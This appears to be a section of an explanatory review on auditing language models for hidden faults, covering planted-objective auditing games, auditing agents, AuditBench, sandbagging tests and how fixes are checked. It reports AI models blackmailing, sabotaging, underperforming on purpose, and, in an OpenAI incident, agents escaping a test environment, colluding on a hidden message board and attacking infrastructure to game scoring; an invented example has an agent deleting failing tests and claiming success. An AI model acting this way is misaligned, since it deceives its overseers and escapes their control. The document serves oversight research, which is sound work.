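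Four teams are too few to show how much access matters, and the three winners had both weights and data, so it is unclear which they needed. Later experiments suggest the data mattered a great deal. AI agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fake documents, but not with one trained on text that left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the first autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search the training data.

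### Agents as investigators

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same auditing game as often as they like because it starts each time without knowing the answer, whereas a person can play only once. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes three such agents.

The first agent played the same game as the four teams and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, as a doctor might anchor on an early diagnosis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance, at least one would find the correct answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

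The second agent wrote tests for behaviors that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic warns that it developed the first agent on the same game it used for the test, so the success rates may not apply elsewhere. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, which makes them imperfect stand-ins for human investigators.

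In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a newer agent on the same model and found that it could do worse with more evidence. Agents did better when they could search only the pretraining text than when they could also search the post-training data. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately. With both, they mostly searched the post-training data, apparently because they assumed that misalignment starts there. That assumption was wrong for this model, and the agents didn't check it, although it had some basis, since OpenAI traced both the goblins and the flattery to post-training.

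### An agent's "root cause"

Anthropic has published the transcript of one investigation of this model, which lasted 781 turns. The agent changed its explanation twice.

| Turn | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reward-model training had given the model a commercial bias. |
| 132 | The model had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study. |
| 779 | The model had learned from coordinated fabricated content across many fields of knowledge. |

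The agent called the last explanation the "root cause" with 95% confidence and attributed 139 behaviors to it. The explanation from turn 132 was closer to the truth.

The agent's best evidence was the more than 630 references to the fictional study that it found by searching the training data. The documents containing them were part of what Anthropic had planted. But a search can show only that the documents were there, not that they caused the behavior, and the agent hadn't retrained the model without them to check.

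The other evidence is weaker. The agent found that system prompts could suppress every behavior and took this as proof that the model had learned them from training content. Suppression would have been just as likely to work if rewards had taught the behaviors, so the likelihood ratio between the two causes is about 1. The agent also noticed the behaviors in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, which it thought no study of reward models would cover, and concluded that there must be more fabricated content. A simpler explanation is that general habits appear across topics. A model with a habit of adding atomic numbers to element names will do so whenever an element comes up, including in conversations about beekeeping.

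The list of 139 behaviors is also hard to believe, given that the fake paper contained only 52 preferences. It includes giving several examples when one is enough, which is common in normal models. The agent's notes show that it knew from the start that the model had a deliberate fault, which may have led it to treat every oddity as a symptom.

In its final explanation, the agent identified part of the origin but left out the second stage of training, in which the model learned to act on the preferences. It also missed the objective that connected the behaviors, which was to please reward models. The agent's evidence supports the claim that fake research documents contributed, but not the broader claim or the 95% figure.

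### AuditBench

Results from a single planted fault may be specific to that fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behavior.

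At first, many models confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers had an automated attacker extract confessions and another model rewrite the replies to remove them. They then trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half to also avoid the original confessions, using KTO, a method that learns from both good and bad examples. The KTO models confessed less.

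The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if an AI judge found that any of them described the planted behavior. Each figure below averages 16 attempts on each model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
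| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper was decisive because it generated many varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

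Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and then imitated the rewritten replies. On models that had learned from demonstrations and then gone through KTO, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter internal activity raised success somewhat on the easiest models but lowered it on average on KTO-trained models.

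Sheshadri and colleagues call one recurring problem the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, and they give three reasons:

- **Neglect.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.
- **Distraction.** Steering toward honesty made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, and agents wasted effort on these false leads. With Petri's transcripts, agents identified one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they identified concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60.
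- **Poor interpretation.** For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. Agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model was writing fixed answers to the tests.

Agents could do much better when they followed up on the evidence. They found one document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The practitioners in Beekman's thesis also had more trouble interpreting tools than obtaining them.

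Allowing ten guesses probably inflates all these rates somewhat, because an agent might list common faults such as flattery and self-promotion for any model. Scoring ten guesses from an agent that had never seen the model would show how much luck contributes.

### Noticing, describing and explaining

"Finding the problem" can mean noticing that a model is faulty, describing what it does wrong, or identifying which part of its training was responsible. For example, one investigator might notice only that a model's answers on foreign policy seem slanted. Another might determine that the model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third might identify the documents or demonstrations that taught it to do so.

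| Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Agent that holds hundreds of conversations | Noticing: its transcripts reveal the behavior to a reviewer |
| Agent that writes tests | Measuring a behavior that someone has already described |
| AuditBench | Describing the behavior |
| Game with the hidden objective | Explaining the habits by their shared motive, which may or may not include the origin |

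In the last test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a report as finding the "root cause" if it established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. An agent could establish this by finding the fake documents, which are part of the origin, or by reading the model's internal activity, which reveals more about the mechanism. The agents that won without access to any training data found the model's motive but did not trace it to a source.

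None of the tests in the table therefore measures how often investigators find the origin of a fault. The nearest figures are 13%, 42%, and the 12% to 15% that Anthropic reported for agents with natural language autoencoders but no training data, and all of them come from the same planted objective. Researchers could extend AuditBench to measure this with little extra work. Half its models were trained on documents and half on demonstrations, so researchers could ask the agent which kind of training each model had received and compare its accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

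### Are planted faults a fair test?

One objection is that planted faults show up in situations unrelated to the behavior. In 2026, researchers tested 76 model organisms by having them continue thousands of three-token openings from ordinary text. They scored each continuation by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, and compared the score with that from a reference model. If a passage has a perplexity of 5 under the model organism and 60 under the reference model, the extra training has probably made it much more likely. For the vast majority of the model organisms, the passages with the largest differences revealed the planted behavior. Some models that were supposed to produce a secret sentence only after a trigger wrote it without one.

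An AuditBench agent that could read these passages succeeded 73% of the time, well above the rate for the best tool in the original study. This result and the readable traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations suggest that a high score may reflect careless planting of the hidden behavior more than skilled investigation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar weakness in the weights. Isolating the main direction of change from training helped substantially with models trained on documents but hardly at all with those trained on demonstrations.

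The benchmarks still have some use despite the leaks. The perplexity method found no sign of deliberate underperformance in models that AISI had built for an auditing game, so some planted behaviors stay hidden. Researchers can also use the method to screen out leaky models before a test.

Planted faults are also simpler than natural ones. Each usually comes from one dataset built for the purpose, whereas GPT-4o's flattery seems to have come from several changes that each looked harmless on its own. But planted faults can be harder to find, because researchers train the models to hide them. Nobody had trained GPT-5.1 to hide its mentions of goblins, and a few people noticed them in ordinary use.

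Investigators have also had successes with natural faults. Anthropic's conversation agent found behaviors that the company described in its assessment of Claude 4, and natural language autoencoders helped trace the unexpected Russian replies to faulty data. But these cases can't provide a success rate without a count of the failures. *Would this change your answer?* reports a broader test on natural behavior, in which agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools that read the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

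### Healthy models and false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so an agent never loses points for suspecting a healthy one. Real investigators also have to clear healthy models. A test's sensitivity is the share of faulty models it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy models it clears.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators judged five models, two of which were underperforming on purpose. The investigators caught one of the two and wrongly flagged all three of the others, for a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of zero. In a second phase, with more methods available, they identified the model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

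Investigators did better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and added two harmless models. An agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of them.

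Two healthy models are too few to establish specificity. A method that cleared healthy models only 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of clearing both (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

High specificity isn't enough either if the fault is rare. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an agent that looks for harmful customized models. With its best set of tools, the agent had a sensitivity of 56.2% at a specificity of 99%. If a company used it on 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 was harmful, it would flag about 56 harmful models and 999 harmless ones.

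| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 56 | 999 |
| Cleared | 44 | 98,901 |

Only 56 of the 1,055 flags, or about 5%, would be correct. In the study itself, where 160 of the 260 audits examined harmful models, about 99% of the flags were correct. The general formula, where *p* is the share of models that are faulty, is

share of flags that are correct = (*p* × sensitivity) / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

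If 1 model in 10 were harmful, the same agent's flags would be right about 86% of the time. Its specificity is also uncertain, because the study included only five harmless models. If its specificity were actually 97%, the company would get three times as many false alarms.

Testing the flagged models again would reduce false alarms. If the second test had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, 32 harmful models and 10 harmless ones would remain flagged. About three quarters of the flags would then be correct, but the two tests together would miss 68 of the 100 harmful models. If the same agent repeated the audit, though, it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

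An investigation that starts from a confirmed failure avoids part of this problem. But the same arithmetic applies when the investigator tests for a rare cause, such as deliberate sabotage.

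## Choosing a fix, checking it and reporting the case

Investigators often get the cause wrong, so a developer needs a fix that will help even if the diagnosis is mistaken, and a way to tell whether the fix worked. The times in this table are approximate.

| Fix | Cost and speed | Likely side effects | How it can hide the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the serving software or tools | Cheap, often hours once someone has found the bug | Removing an old workaround can expose another bug | A filter blocks the damage while the model keeps attempting it |
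| Change the prompt | Almost free, takes minutes | Can worsen unrelated answers | The tendency stays in the weights, and another prompt can set it off |
| Change the reward | Needs more reinforcement learning, often weeks | The model may lose a useful habit or find another way to score well | Penalizing visible signs of misbehavior can teach the model to conceal it |
| Filter the training data | Searching is cheap but retraining isn't | Useful examples go too | The remaining data may teach the same behavior in a less obvious form |
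| Retrain on better examples | Usually days for a short extra stage | Can shift unrelated behavior | The model may improve only in situations that resemble the examples |
| Intervene on internal components | Quick for anyone with the weights, but must run during every reply | Incoherent text and weaker skills | Other components can still produce the behavior |

A prompt change can do more than Jeong (2026) suggests in *M-CARE*, which calls it "palliative at best" when the fault lies in the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's propensity to attack infrastructure in such tests can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. The prompt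 and software protect customers, but the internal test in which the incident happened ran without them.

It often makes sense to apply a quick fix at once and a lasting one later, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Even a lasting fix needs checking again on the next model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

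### Improvement as evidence

A fix that works doesn't confirm the diagnosis if it would probably have helped anyway, as with the extra alignment training that improved a copy of Mythos 5. Suppose a team thinks that certain flawed examples taught an agent to fake test results. Adding thousands of honest examples might help 90% of the time if the team is right and 75% of the time if it is wrong, so success would be only weak evidence for the diagnosis (a likelihood ratio of 1.2). Retraining without the suspected examples might help 80% of the time if the team is right and 10% if it is wrong, so success would be much stronger evidence (a ratio of 8), even though adding honest examples may be the better repair.

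Drug safety researchers check whether a side effect returns when a patient restarts the drug. Doing this deliberately can be dangerous for a patient, but a developer can safely put the suspected cause back into a test copy of a model. If the fault returns, the improvement after the fix is much less likely to have been a coincidence.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows that a fix can succeed on one test and fail on others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

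| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

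The researchers produced the third and fourth sets by telling the model to reason about ethics while it wrote the answers, then deleting that instruction before training. The advice set differed more from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The set's quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and misbehavior was 19% without that step.

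Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audit that compared the models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Such training also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A team should therefore design the fix without using some of its tests, then use those tests to check it.

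Kutasov and colleagues also considered three possible causes of the blackmail: safety training that accidentally rewarded it, bad habits carried over from other training, or a gap in safety training that left the model imitating AIs from its pretraining text. They favor the third because nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail.

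These results make the gap a plausible cause, but good examples could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. The researchers rule out the other two causes partly because behavior kept improving during later reinforcement learning. That stage used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether training for other skills was to blame. Retraining with and without the tasks for other skills would test this more directly.

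### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Fixing the model may not address the reasons people failed to catch the fault. Hospitals look for these reasons through root cause analysis. After a serious error, such as an operation on the wrong leg, a team from several departments reconstructs what happened from records and interviews. The team asks why each step occurred, lists the contributing factors, recommends changes and should later measure whether the changes worked.

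Safety specialists rank the recommendations by strength. A feeding tube that can't connect to an intravenous line is a strong measure because it works even when a nurse is exhausted. Training and new policies are weak because they depend on people remembering them.

There is little evidence that root cause analysis prevents recurrence. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed 21 studies and found only two with some evidence that it had made patients safer. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined root cause analyses from a US academic hospital and found that training was among the most common recommendations and that the same kinds of event kept happening. The method may still help, since serious errors are so rare that a single hospital would struggle to detect a drop, but completing an analysis is not evidence that the problem is solved.

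Some critics object to the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, an anesthesiologist, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that accidents in complex systems need several faults at once, none sufficient alone. On this view, the "root" is just the point where investigators stopped asking why. Defenders reply that a good analysis already looks for several causes, and that a hospital still has to decide which ones to fix. In 2015, the US National Patient Safety Foundation conceded that the term "root cause analysis" wrongly suggests a single cause, and proposed "root cause analyses and actions" instead.

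The critics are right to object to the phrase "root cause", but the reply's defense of the work also holds. People investigating a model can also measure how much each contributing factor mattered by rerunning the incident without it.

The Hugging Face incident had both technical and organizational causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to the test. In late May, one team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed.

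Calling any one of these the root cause would hide the others. OpenAI's more isolated test environments are a strong measure as hospitals use the term, clearer rules about when to escalate a concern are weaker, and its new alerts fall somewhere in between. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A fairer check would use incidents that the company didn't use to improve the monitors.

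### Case reports and disease names

Jeong proposes M-CARE, a standard format for reporting model failures, similar to the case reports used in medicine. Each report has 13 sections, including the model and its setup, the behavior that prompted the investigation, the findings, a differential diagnosis, the treatment and a follow-up plan. It also rates the case on four axes: the model's own tendencies, its instructions, how well the two fit together, and the surrounding context.

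The paper describes 20 cases and sorts them into five categories by presumed cause. One case belongs to two categories.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Side effects of training on human ratings | 7 |
| Instructions that override the model's own tendencies | 4 |
| Problems with context and memory | 2 |
| Differences in how easily instructions change a model | 3 |
| Stress, measurement problems and borderline cases | 5 |

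The most useful part is a four-level scale for the strength of the evidence. Jeong counts eight cases at the lowest level, all from one AI agent reporting on itself. Eleven are at the second level, and one is a controlled experiment. No outside group has replicated any of the cases.

In the controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds without special instructions and about 20% when told to be competitive. Jeong calls this "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override" and ranks five games by how strongly instructions affected play. The ranking is shaky because two games with similar raw changes got very different scores after rescaling. Instructions changed the chosen measure by 24 percentage points in chess and 22 in the word game Codenames, but the rescaled scores were 0.10 and 0.35.

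A case report can show that a behavior is possible and describe it well enough for others to recognize it. Doctors first recognized AIDS through a cluster of such reports. But a handful of selected cases can't show how common a behavior is or, without controls, what caused it. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

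Disease names can make a description sound like an explanation. The self-reporting agent received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, asked no clarifying questions and got 54% of the tasks right. Jeong diagnoses "Clarification Aversion Syndrome" and attributes it to training that penalized signs of uncertainty. Saying that the agent doesn't ask questions because it has this syndrome is circular, and the training explanation rests on the agent's own account. Telling the agent to ask for clarification eliminated rework for ten days, but this instruction would probably have worked whatever the cause.

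Jeong acknowledges that four of the syndromes found in this agent may be parts of a single pattern. Sorting cases by cause also forces an investigator to name a cause before anyone has tested it. The report format and evidence levels are worth borrowing, but the syndromes need better evidence before investigators adopt them.

### Second opinions

A company that investigates its own model has a stake in the findings, so it matters on what terms outsiders can check them. OpenAI's terms varied during 2026. In June, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could state whether important evidence was missing.

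Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for evaluators in October. A METR team now has roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic can't veto its reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. It could remove anything non-public, which it said was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

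OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on the Hugging Face incident on August 26. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91.

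| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | Almost no direct quotations in the technical report | Many quotations |
| Why agents attacked | Mainly to cheat by finding solutions, helped by persistence and influence from other agents | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it |
| Origin in training | Training reinforced complex cheating, and unauthorized communication probably grew out of training in teamwork | Outside the agreed scope |
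| Company's failures | Missing monitors and a warning that never reached the right people | Outside the agreed scope |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticized OpenAI's technical report for including too few quotations, although the company's blog post includes some. The accounts of motive differ less than the table suggests. OpenAI also found that many agents already had the answer and kept going because they thought the scoring program would reject it. Both reports treat the behavior as misaligned, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway.

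This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two investigations were fully independent. OpenAI supplied the data for both, and its report drew partly on the outside team's work. The outside team couldn't run the main model, so it couldn't test its explanations by changing the situation. It also depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 long transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The team noticed that Sol often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was reviewing.

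There was no second opinion on where the behavior came from. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. This suggests the behavior came from training, but OpenAI's summary describes no retraining without the suspected tasks, and OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training from the outside report.

### A one-page report

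A short standard report makes gaps like these easy to see. It should give a separate confidence level for the trigger, the mechanism and the origin, since an investigator may know one but not the others. The entries here describe an invented case.

| Section | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | While repairing a payment program, the agent deleted failing tests and told the user that all tests had passed. |
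| Rate | 26 of 200 runs, or 13% (95% confidence interval 9% to 18%). An older model did it in 1 of 200. |
| Rivals considered | The agent thought the tests were obsolete; the instructions were ambiguous; it had learned a shortcut; it meant to deceive the user; none of these. |
| Tests | Stating that the tests were current: 24 of 200. Making the bug easy to repair: 3 of 200. Clarifying the instructions: 25 of 200. Not tested: internal components, rewards and training data. |
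| Confidence | High that difficult repairs trigger the behavior. Moderate that it is a learned shortcut. Origin unknown. |
| What would change the conclusion | The agent deletes tests just as often on other easy repairs, or mainly when it expects no review. |
| Fix and check | Block the agent from deleting tests now. Before retraining, set aside new tasks on which it could fake success in other ways, and use them to check the result. |
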